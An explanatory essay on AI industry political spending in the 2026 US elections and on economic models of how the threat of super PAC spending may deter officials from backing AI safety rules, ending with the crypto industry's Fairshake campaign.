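# Industry political spending and officials' support for AI safety rules

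## What is AI industry political spending, and which rules is it about?

AI industry political spending is the money that artificial intelligence companies, their executives and their investors put into influencing elections and laws. In the United States it goes through lobbyists, campaign donations, political committees and nonprofit groups. Technology companies used all of these long before AI became a political issue, but election spending by groups devoted solely to AI policy began in August 2025. That month saw the launch of Leading the Future, a network of committees backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, which supports candidates who want a single, lighter national rule for AI. Public First, a rival network with money from the AI company Anthropic, appeared within months and supports candidates who want stricter rules. Over the 2026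 congressional campaign, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own count, more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

The two networks are fighting mainly over AI safety rules, which are laws that require developers of the most capable AI systems to publish safety plans, report incidents, accept audits or take similar precautions. The question is whether this spending, or the threat of it, changes what officials are willing to support.

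### How the money reaches politics

Lobbying is paid, direct contact with officials to influence law or policy. Federal law doesn't limit spending on it but requires disclosure. According to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), a yearly audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a lobbying firm must register once it receives or expects more than $3,500 from a client in a quarter. A company with its own lobbyists must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 in a quarter. Each quarter, they report the client, the lobbyists' names, the general subject, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the amount received or spent. A reader can learn that an AI company spent a given amount and lobbied the Senate, but not which senators its lobbyists met or what position they took. The information in the filings is fairly reliable. GAO estimated that lobbyists could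 document the reported income or expenses for 94 percent of them.

Direct contributions go to a candidate's own campaign and are tightly limited. An individual may give $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so an individual can give each candidate up to $7,000, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. A corporation may not give its own funds to a federal candidate, but it may sponsor a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary donations and, once established, can give up to $5,000 per candidate per election. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have such PACs and Nvidia does not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly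 candidates*. Many employees of one company can also give to the same candidate. By early 2026, Anthropic staff had given $168,500 to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who championed an AI safety law and was running for Congress, which would take at least 25 people at $7,000 each.

Super PACs are exempt from these limits because they operate independently of candidates' campaigns. They emerged from two court rulings in 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend their own funds on independent expenditures, which openly support or oppose a candidate but are not planned with any campaign. A federal appeals court then held in *SpeechNow* that the government could not cap contributions to committees that make only such expenditures. A super PAC may therefore accept any amount from a person, company or union, but nothing from foreign nationals,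 federal contractors or national banks, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. It may not give to a candidate or share certain plans and timing with one. Candidates may ask donors to give up to $5,000 to a super PAC, according to the commission, but donors may give more. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2026, more than 3,500 times what he could give any one candidate directly.

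Defenders of super PACs see them as an outlet for free speech, while opponents see them as a way around limits meant to prevent corruption. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes both positions and a gap in disclosure. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor may itself be an organisation that got its money from elsewhere.

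That organisation is often a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code. It may run advertisements, campaign on issues and give to super PACs, and it must name its contributors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) only in narrow circumstances. The nonprofit at the centre of Public First, Public First Action, does not disclose its donors. Outsiders know of Anthropic's $20 million gift to it because Anthropic announced the gift, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). The gift came with a condition that the money go to educating the public on AI policy and not to elections. When one of the network's super PACs reported receiving $50,000 from Public First Action, its filing named the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors.

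On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Super PACs and nonprofits still may not coordinate with candidates, according to *Supreme Court Strikes Down Political Party Coordinated Expenditure Limits*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The Court's reasoning matters more here than the result. The Federal Election Commission's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of a contribution for an official act, or the appearance of one, and that preventing "undue influence" no longer justifies a restriction. If a legislator drops a bill because a super PAC might campaign against her, she has not exchanged an official act for a contribution, so campaign finance law as the Court now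 reads it offers little remedy.

Enforcement also lapsed. The FEC fell below its minimum of four commissioners on 1 May 2025, and a year later it still could not investigate or fine anyone, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*. The rules stayed in force, as Garrett (2025) pointed out in a Congressional Research Service report, and the Justice Department could still prosecute criminal violations.

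### Primaries and safe seats

A candidate for Congress normally has to win a primary, where voters choose each party's nominee, and then the general election in November, where the nominees face each other. Many districts lean so heavily towards one party that its nominee is almost certain to win in November, so the primary usually decides who wins the seat. A Democrat who holds one of these safe seats has little to fear from any Republican, whatever she does about AI, but she could lose the primary to another Democrat with enough money to become known.

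Money also tends to have more effect in a primary, where fewer people vote, the candidates share a party label, and many voters haven't heard of any of them. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought spending there did more to build name recognition and shape candidates' views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a report by the technology site TechCrunch.

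The spending records fit that account. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC filings that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and that by late October only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge and the observers he interviewed attributed the low autumn spending to public anger at AI. But Leading the Future's stated preference for primaries would produce much the same pattern even if public anger had no effect, so the totals alone cannot show which explanation is right.

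### What AI safety rules require

California's SB 53, for example, covers frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects employees who disclose safety concerns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a draft federal bill of June 2026 defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious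 injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must occur when a model helps to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

AI safety rules are a small part of state AI law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States have also legislated on deepfakes, workplace surveillance, algorithmic discrimination and data privacy, and the industry's complaints about state law are often about those subjects.

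### States or Congress

Much of the dispute is about whether Congress or the states should write the rules. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, while states continued to pass AI laws. Under federal preemption, a federal law would override state laws on the same matter. In July 2025, the Senate rejected one attempt at preemption 99 to 1, a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years.

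Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, said at a Washington panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim is one standard a company can follow in all fifty states (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). As an example of conflicting duties, he said some online safety laws require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it needs to do so. He added that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of states where compliance is too hard. Others stress competition with China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). A CCIA economist estimated that preemption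 would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent analyst has produced it.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, answered Schruers on the same panel. He said states had stepped in because Congress had not acted, and that their different approaches give federal lawmakers examples to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to a proposal in Congress to hold off state rules for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Public First, called state lawmakers a "backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled for two decades. Critics mainly fear that preemption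 would remove state laws without replacing them. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

Each argument is weaker on AI safety rules than on AI law in general. Schruers's example of a direct conflict comes from age verification, while the safety laws of California and New York closely resemble each other. California's framework requirement starts at $500 million in revenue, so it poses little threat to small firms. The opposing objection, that preemption leaves a void, does not apply to a federal bill with duties of its own. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would make frontier developers publish risk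 plans, report incidents and submit to independent review. In return, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas.

The remaining dispute over such a bill is whether states may go further. In November 2026 Trahan proposed changing the bill to floor preemption, which removes only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A floor addresses most of the critics' objection, but companies would still face any stricter rules that states add, and they want a national standard to end that situation.

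### Money on both sides

Both networks accept some federal regulation, and their leaders' stated positions are closer than their spending suggests. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told CNBC that his group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposes state laws as such. Carson said that preemption would be natural if Congress produced a comprehensive federal approach. Individual companies' positions are also mixed. OpenAI's president is among Leading the Future's largest donors, yet OpenAI, like Anthropic, helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. Meta, which owns Facebook, separately plans to put $65 million into super PACs for state elections.

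AI industry political spending can be a threat or a source of support for an official weighing a safety bill. Strictly speaking, it deters an official only if they would otherwise back a rule but hold off because they expect backing it to hurt them politically. Industry rewards for a legislator who disliked the rule from the start are not deterrence.

Advocates of regulation disagree about how often industry spending deters officials. In early 2026, Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that Carson also leads, discussed the record of the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, in the 2024 elections. "Democrats and Republicans are scared they're going to replicate that model," he told Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times republished. After the November elections, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective,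 thought members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending.

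## How can money change an official's decision before any of it is spent?

Calidas said that Democrats and Republicans feared a repeat of the Fairshake campaign, that is, spending against them that had not yet happened. Economists have worked out when such a fear could change policy, but for a long time their models of political influence left it out. In those models, interest groups offered bribes or campaign contributions in exchange for policies, so an official who wanted no money had no reason to give way.

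### Threats against honest officials

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models an interest group that can use only threats. The policymaker is honest and able and wants re-election, and the best policy for the public depends on circumstances that change at random. Without an interest group, the wish for re-election leads the policymaker to choose the best policy every time. The model then adds a "nasty" group, which threatens the policymaker before the decision and harasses them afterward if it dislikes the choice. Under that pressure, the policymaker chooses the best policy only in some circumstances and a bad one in the others.

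Appointing people who don't take money, the easy remedy suggested by the older theory, may not be enough. Di Tella told ProMarket, a publication of the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago, that he knew good people in government who took nothing and still could not deliver good regulation. They thought about the costs to themselves and their families and avoided hurting established interests. He summarized the pressure groups' message as "if you take away our rents, we can hurt you back", where rents are profits that depend on favourable policy.

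*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), named after the Colombian drug cartels' offer of silver or lead, combines bribes and threats in one model. The punishments it covers include lawsuits, smear campaigns and paid negative advertising, such as a super PAC's attack ads. A group may punish an official to change her decision, to get a friendlier person into the job, or to tie up an opponent by making her spend time answering attacks. A super PAC that defeats a candidate gets a friendlier officeholder whatever other officials conclude from the race, so the spending alone doesn't prove that it meant to frighten anyone.

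### Why a working threat costs little

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, applied the idea to elections. Their model has two candidates for a seat and an interest group that wants a particular favour, such as a tariff, and doesn't care who wins. The group first tells each candidate how much it will give, and the amount can depend on both candidates' positions. In earlier models, the group could pay a candidate only for her own position. The candidates then choose simultaneously how far to support the favour, and the group pays what it promised. Voters dislike the favour, so a candidate loses some votes by supporting it, but campaign money wins other votes.

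Suppose the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would cost her the $2,000 and give her opponent $10,000, a swing of $12,000, so she gives as much support as a $12,000 donation would have bought. The weaker candidate receives nothing, but his rival would get $10,000 from the group instead of $2,000 if he refused, so he gives $8,000 worth of support. The group has obtained $20,000 worth of support for $2,000.

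In the simplest version of the model that Chamon and Kaplan solve, the law caps donations at some amount, m. In a close race, both candidates give the group support worth m and neither receives anything, because each is responding only to the threat of a donation to the other. In a lopsided race, the group gives the favourite m and she gives support worth 2m, because she gains one donation and prevents one to her opponent. Spending would therefore be a poor guide to influence, since the group also influences candidates in close races, where it spends nothing.

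"The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions" uses the sugar industry to show how much money PACs could threaten to give without spending it. The General Accounting Office estimated that subsidies and import barriers earned American sugar producers about $1 billion in 1998, while the industry contributed $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. Of its 17 PACs, 11 still had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most a PAC could give one candidate across a primary and a general election. If all 11 stood ready to give that sum to the opponent of any House member who refused them, each member would face a threat of $110,000. Across 435 seats, the threats would total $48 million, or 40 times what the sugar PACs actually gave in House races.

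This calculation counts the same reserves 435 times, once for each House member. That is reasonable as long as nearly everyone complies, because the group then rarely has to spend them. But the 17 PACs together held only $800,000, enough for about seven such races. If a tenth of the House had refused at once, the industry could have punished only a few of them.

Violent threats show the same pattern in an extreme form. In June 2002, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned, according to press reports that Dal Bó and colleagues collected in a 2006 paper. Counting only the killings would miss nearly all of the campaign's effect. Attack advertisements are lawful and threaten only a career, so officials can resist them far more easily, but here too observers see punishment only when an official refuses.

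Chamon and Kaplan expected the 2010 rulings that led to super PACs to increase the influence of interest groups, because a group could now threaten to spend any amount. They could not say whether total spending would rise, since a large group might spend less if the threat alone got it what it wanted, while smaller groups would probably spend more. The amount spent therefore can't confirm or refute their theory, whether it is the $54 million that Leading the Future spent or much less.

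### What the contribution records support

Chamon and Kaplan did test other predictions, using federal records of PAC contributions in House general elections from 1984 to 1990. They counted a PAC as a special interest if it gave each party between 25 and 75 percent of its money, and treated the rest as partisan groups that care who wins.

Standard models predict that a special interest will divide its money evenly between the two candidates in a very close race, whereas Chamon and Kaplan predict that it will never give to both. They found that only 7.4 percent of special-interest money went on donations that cancelled each other out in races where the winner had 51 percent or less, and 0.5 percent in lopsided races. Special interests also gave more to safe winners, who received about $182,000 each on average, than to candidates in close races, who received $133,000 (in 2010 dollars). Partisan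 groups gave less to safe winners ($112,000) than to candidates in close races ($161,000).

The patterns fit the model, but they also fit a simpler explanation. A company that wants a friendly hearing from whoever holds the seat will give to the likely winner and ignore the opponent, even if it threatens nobody. The records cover only where money went, so they cannot show whether a threat changed an official's position. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document. Their main example of retaliation is the tobacco industry, whose PACs split their money almost evenly between the parties in 1990 but gave 79 percent of it to Republicans by 1998, after Democrats had backed laws and lawsuits against the industry.

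The model also simplifies in ways that matter for AI. It has a single interest group, so no other group can help a threatened candidate, as Public First might. It leaves out primaries, where interest groups often punish candidates, as Chamon and Kaplan note, and where the AI networks put most of their money. It also assumes that every voter dislikes what the group wants. If a single national AI rule would serve the public better, as its supporters argue, an official who gives in to the group loses fewer votes and does less harm.

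### Why punishing one official can pay

All of this assumes that the group would carry out its threat. Once a legislator has voted for a safety rule, spending $10 million against her doesn't undo the vote, and the group could keep the money. An official who realizes this may ignore the threat.

The economist Reinhard Selten described the difficulty in 1978 as the chain-store paradox. A chain has shops in many towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open. The chain can respond with a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. A price war is worthwhile only if it deters later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the chain will share. The rival in the town before can work this out, so a price war there deters nobody either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. If the players are perfectly rational and know everything about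 each other, the chain never fights, which few people would expect of a real chain store.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early rivals if the rivals think there is even a small chance that it always fights, whatever it costs. Later rivals may see it fight and take it for a chain that always does.

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) applies the argument to politics. In its model, a pressure group meets a series of officials one at a time, asks each for a favour and offers a payment. If the official refuses, the group may punish him at some cost to itself. Each official has seen what happened to earlier ones but doesn't know whether the group is "tough" and always punishes, or "weak" and would rather avoid the cost. Some officials refuse whatever the terms. A weak group punishes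 them to build a reputation for toughness, because later officials who fear punishment will accept a smaller payment.

A weak group needs less doubt among officials when it has more of them left to meet. In the paper's numerical example, a punishment costs the group 1 unit and the official 1.3. The formula implies that with ten officials to go, a weak group will always punish a refusal if officials see at least a 0.1 percent chance that it is tough. That chance must be about 6 percent with five officials to go and 77 percent with two. Below those levels, the group punishes some of the time and still gets a discount. The last official is the only one a weak group has no reason to punish.

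Congress suits this kind of reputation well, since elections come every two years and none is known to be the last. But in the model a punishment always hurts its target, while a super PAC can spend heavily and lose. Officials who watched Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores could learn both whether the network was willing to spend on this issue and whether its money worked. If the network spent heavily and lost, they would have more reason to believe it was willing to spend, but less reason to believe its money worked.

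Spending heavily on one race is worthwhile because other members of Congress are watching. A $10 million campaign costs about $18,700 for each of the 535 members who watch it, less than twice the $10,000 a PAC can give one candidate. Spending $10 million against every member would cost $5.35 billion. But the $18,700 figure understates the cost of reaching members who might be influenced, because many have no interest in AI or won't face voters for years. If only 50 are seriously considering a safety bill, the campaign costs $200,000 for each member whose mind it might change.

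### When an official stays silent

A simple inequality brings these pieces together. An official who would like to back a rule stays silent when

p × (d − c) × V > B

Here p is the chance that the industry targets her if she backs the rule, and d is how far her chance of holding the seat falls if it does. c is the part of that loss she recovers, since voters may resent the attack or a rival network may spend on her side. V is what the seat is worth to her, and B is what she gains by backing the rule, including her own satisfaction and any votes it wins her. The left side is her expected loss, and she stays silent if it is larger than B.

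Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official values her seat at 100 and backing the rule at 0.4. If she backs it, she sees a 10 percent chance of an industry-funded attack. An attack would cut her chance of holding the seat by 6 percentage points, and she would win back 1 point. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5, which exceeds 0.4, so she stays silent. If she could win back 4 points, the loss would be 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.2 and she would back the rule. At 2 points, the loss would equal 0.4. Opponents of the industry therefore need to offset just over a third of the attack's effect for her to back the rule. If she won back more points than she lost, the attack would help her and she might welcome it.

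The value of p needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. A network looks for people who have backed rules it dislikes, so an official's chance of being a target depends on how many such people there are. Leading the Future's $54 million would pay for five campaigns at $10 million each. If Leading the Future instead chose at random from the 535 members of Congress, each member would have less than a 1 percent chance of being a target. The expected loss in the example would drop to about 0.05, and hardly anyone would have reason to be afraid.

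| Illustration: five campaigns, d = 0.06, c = 0.01, V = 100, B = 0.4 | p | Expected loss | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 members back the rule | 0.17 | 0.83 | stays silent |
| 62 members back the rule | 0.081 | 0.403 | stays silent |
| 63 members back the rule | 0.079 | 0.397 | backs the rule |
| 200 members back the rule | 0.025 | 0.125 | backs the rule |

With these numbers, the threat stops working once 63 members are willing to act together. A limited budget that can intimidate a lone sponsor has little effect on a large group, as with the sugar PACs and their seven races. A recorded vote like the Senate's 99 to 1 against the moratorium leaves no small group to single out. A bill is more vulnerable earlier, when it needs its first sponsors and none of them knows how many others will follow.

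Officials don't calculate like this, and they have only rough impressions of p and d. That helps a group that is good at publicity, because an announced budget or a well-reported first campaign can raise both impressions well above what the money could deliver. A defeat can also lower them quickly.

When an interest group threatens an official's re-election, a more valuable seat makes her easier to deter because she has more to lose. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella argue that the public should make office more rewarding, so that policymakers have more reason to choose good policies despite harassment. That advice suits a different case, in which the group harms the official personally and voters decide whether she stays in office.

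### What the theory predicts

If industry money deters officials, the effect should be strongest among those with insecure seats, because d is larger for them. These include officials whose party is safe in the general election but who could lose their primary. Members who have announced their retirement should be affected least, unless they hope for another office or a job in the industry.

The effect should also be greater on officials who hold their views weakly. An official who has worked on AI safety for years has a high B, so the model predicts that she will carry on despite the threat. The threat is more likely to sway a colleague who thinks the bill is a good idea but has a dozen other priorities.

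Officials are easier to influence on issues that few voters follow. Backing a rule on such an issue wins few votes, so B is low, and voters who don't know about the rule won't resent an attack on the person who wrote it, so c is low as well. An industry super PAC can also run advertisements about something else, which keeps the issue obscure. If AI becomes an issue voters care about, the same money should deter fewer officials.

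The model also suggests that the effects will appear early and attract little notice, so most of them will not show up in counts of votes on final passage. An official who reverses a public vote draws attention and looks weak, which hurts her more than never having taken a position. She can avoid the threat at little political risk by not introducing a bill, not cosponsoring a colleague's, or saying nothing in committee. She can also soften a bill, for instance by dropping independent audits but keeping the duty to publish a safety plan, which makes her a less attractive target and lets her keep part of the credit.

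Some of the effect may come before anyone takes office. In the 2006 model of Dal Bó and colleagues, citizens choose between public office and private work. Threats make office less attractive, so the ablest candidates, who have the best alternatives, stay away. For AI policy, this would mean that some people who favour strict rules never run, or run without campaigning on the subject, and neither would appear in campaign records.

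### Agreement, party pressure and caution

A legislator who says nothing about AI safety, or who removes audit requirements from her bill, may be acting for reasons unrelated to industry money.

An official may hold back because she agrees with the industry. Officials who accept its case for a single national rule would hold back even if no super PAC existed. But industry money can help elect people who already think this way. The money would then change policy without deterring any official.

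Party pressure can produce the same silence. A member whose leaders oppose a bill risks her committee seat and her colleagues' goodwill by supporting it. Her party also affects how much an outside attack can hurt her. Di Tella told ProMarket that parties often left individual reformers to face retaliation alone. An official who expects that treatment may give in to an industry threat that her party's support would have made harmless, in which case the threat and her party both help explain her silence.

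Ordinary caution is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2007) argues that public-spirited regulators may make inefficient decisions just to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of public view. According to Dal Bó and colleagues' reputation paper, an earlier version of her study found that US states where regulators served shorter terms held fewer reviews of electricity companies' rates and had higher household prices. These regulators, whether appointed or elected, had careers to protect, and no super PAC was involved. A legislator has similar reasons to wait when the subject is technical, expert advice is contradictory and the governor might veto the bill.

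The prediction about insecure seats doesn't separate these explanations, because officials in those seats are also likely to be more cautious in general and more dependent on their party's help. Comparisons over time are more useful. If an official backed a rule, went quiet soon after a super PAC announced its plans, and became outspoken again after deciding to retire, then agreement is a poor explanation, and caution is a weaker one if nothing else about the bill had changed. Comparing AI safety bills with equally technical bills that no super PAC opposes would also help. Such clear cases are rare, because super PAC networks tend to form as an issue becomes prominent, which is also when party leaders take positions and lobbyists begin to visit.

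Asking the officials doesn't settle it either. A legislator who dropped a bill out of fear has good reason to give another explanation, and one who dropped it for lack of votes may prefer to blame big money. Campaigners on both sides also benefit from the story that fear changed the decision, because a super PAC gains when officials believe it is powerful, and its opponents can raise money by describing the fear it causes.

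## What did earlier research and the crypto industry's campaign show?

Officials who give in to a threat of campaign spending against them rarely admit it, so researchers have mostly studied donations, meetings and votes, which they can count. Their work shows what ordinary campaign money buys, and studies of advertising give a rough idea of how much an attack can hurt a candidate. The closest precedent for the threat itself is the campaign by the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which attacked critics in two successive elections while Congress was considering the industry's bills.

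### Donors and meetings

In 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, requested meetings with House offices to seek cosponsors for a bill banning a chemical. Kalla and Broockman (2016) turned these requests into an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. The experiment covered the offices of 191 House members from the same party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting.

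Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar members and districts, then randomly picked one office in each group to receive an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email with "local constituents" instead. About half the offices agreed to a meeting in either case, but the visitors described as donors met more senior people.

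| Most senior person at the meeting | Visitors described as constituents (127 offices) | Visitors described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior staffer | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

A member or chief of staff met the visitors in 8 of the 64 offices that knew about the donations and in 3 of the 127 that didn't. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap, but its true size is uncertain because there were so few meetings.

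The emails did not describe the visitors as donors to the member they wanted to see. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a member might hope for a donation later, or might want to keep the visitors from giving to an opponent, which would be a response to a mild threat. The experiment cannot separate that second motive from the hope of a donation, or from a scheduler's guess that a group with donors cared more about the bill. It also can't show that the meetings changed policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal shares from both groups.

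### Donations and votes

Economists have long wondered why companies give so little to politicians if donations buy policy. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) points out that companies could easily have given more. Only 4 percent of PAC donations to congressional candidates came near the legal limit, and 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC at all.

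A review of nearly 40 studies of whether PAC money predicted how members of Congress voted concluded that donations have little effect on votes. In about three quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's position. The studies that did find an effect shared a weakness. Groups tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, so a link between donations and votes doesn't show that the money changed any votes.

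Ansolabehere and colleagues then ran their own test on House votes from 1978 to 1994. They used the US Chamber of Commerce's scores, which run from 0 to 100 according to how often a member votes with the business lobby. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs raised a member's score by at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the district's score by more than 30. When they compared each member's scores across years, which removes the effect of lasting personal beliefs, the effect of donations disappeared.

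The economist Thomas Stratmann reached a different conclusion by following House members between two votes on similar banking legislation, in 1991 and 1998. Members who received more money from banks became more likely to vote as the banks wanted, and junior members responded most. In 2005 he also pooled the results of earlier studies instead of counting how many were significant, and he rejected the claim that money had no effect. Counting can mislead when the effect is modest, because many small studies will each fail to detect it.

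His work on narrower subjects points the same way. By his estimate, the sugar industry's $192,000 in donations turned a likely 203–210 defeat in the House in 1985 into a 267–146 victory. An average over the 12 to 20 bills that the Chamber scores in each two-year Congress could easily hide an effect confined to sugar or banking rules, which few voters follow. Ansolabehere and colleagues allow that a market for votes might exist in "certain policy niches".

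Neither side of this dispute measured threats, which can change a vote without any donation. The research also covers a period when unlimited outside spending was minor. In the 2000 elections, PACs spent about $20 million on independent expenditures, while candidates and parties raised roughly $3 billion. Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, according to NDTV Profit.

That growth weakens one argument made by Ansolabehere and colleagues, that interest groups have little leverage because politicians can raise enough from individuals. To match a $10 million attack in 2026, a candidate would need more than 1,400 people to give the $7,000 maximum. *How to Win Elections and Influence Politicians* (2026), a law review article co-written by a lawyer for the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, describes the same shift, in which donors who reached the legal limits moved their money to outside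 groups.

### How much an attack can hurt

Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on whether campaigns change voters' minds in a 2018 paper. Most of the experiments tested door-to-door visits, phone calls or mail. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns changed some minds in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Contact long before a general election also changed some minds, but the effect faded.

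Television advertising is harder to test by experiment, because a station broadcasts to a whole region. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, instead compared places that saw different amounts of advertising, including neighbouring counties in different television markets. They covered contests from president down to state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. Advertising had a much larger effect in races for lower offices, and it worked more by changing voters' opinions of the candidates than by raising turnout.

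HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?* cites an earlier version of the study, which estimated that a campaign gains about 0.2 percentage points of the vote by running 1,000 more advertisements than its opponent. Vavreck told The New Republic that "the effects of advertising are small and go away quickly", but that small effects can still matter in a close race.

Together, the two bodies of research suggest that officials have the most reason to fear a super PAC in a primary, especially if voters hardly know them. A long-serving senator in a general election has less reason to worry, since most voters already have a view of him and his party. Sides and colleagues studied contests between parties, so applying their results to primaries is an inference, though the 2018 experiments support it. Officials may also fear super PACs more than the research justifies, because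 an average effect near zero is little comfort to an incumbent whose race could be decided by one point.

### What people in politics told interviewers

For *The New Soft Money* (2014), Tokaji and Strause interviewed candidates, members of Congress, staff and campaign operatives about the outside groups that had grown since the 2010 court rulings. Soft money originally meant the unlimited gifts that parties could collect until Congress banned them in 2002. Tokaji and Strause wrote that this money bought access, like cash for a nightclub bouncer. They compared the outside groups' money to "a bulge in one's jacket pocket, an implied threat against those who refuse" (quoted in City Ethics' *Quote of the Day*).

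The interviews also gave reasons to doubt the power of outside spending. Several operatives complained that disreputable consultants were using the new groups to fleece donors, according to a review on the website of the Brennan Center, a law institute that favours tighter campaign finance rules. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes such rules, dismissed the research as the usual complaints of people who want more regulation of political speech.

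The interviews are good evidence that people in Congress thought of outside money as a threat. They can't show how many decisions the money changed, and a politician attacked by outside groups might well overstate their power. In a later essay, Tokaji and Strause urged researchers to connect what donors do during a campaign with the lobbying that follows. The crypto industry's record makes that possible, because its demands, its targets and the votes are public.

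### Fairshake's 2024 campaign

Fairshake gets most of its money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz, which later backed Leading the Future. Its two affiliates are Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, took an aggressive approach to crypto, according to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Crypto companies objected and wanted Congress to write lighter rules and give most of the oversight to a smaller regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

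The crypto industry's network spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. Sledge describes its strategy as building a huge reserve of money, punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and funding allies or potential allies in both parties.

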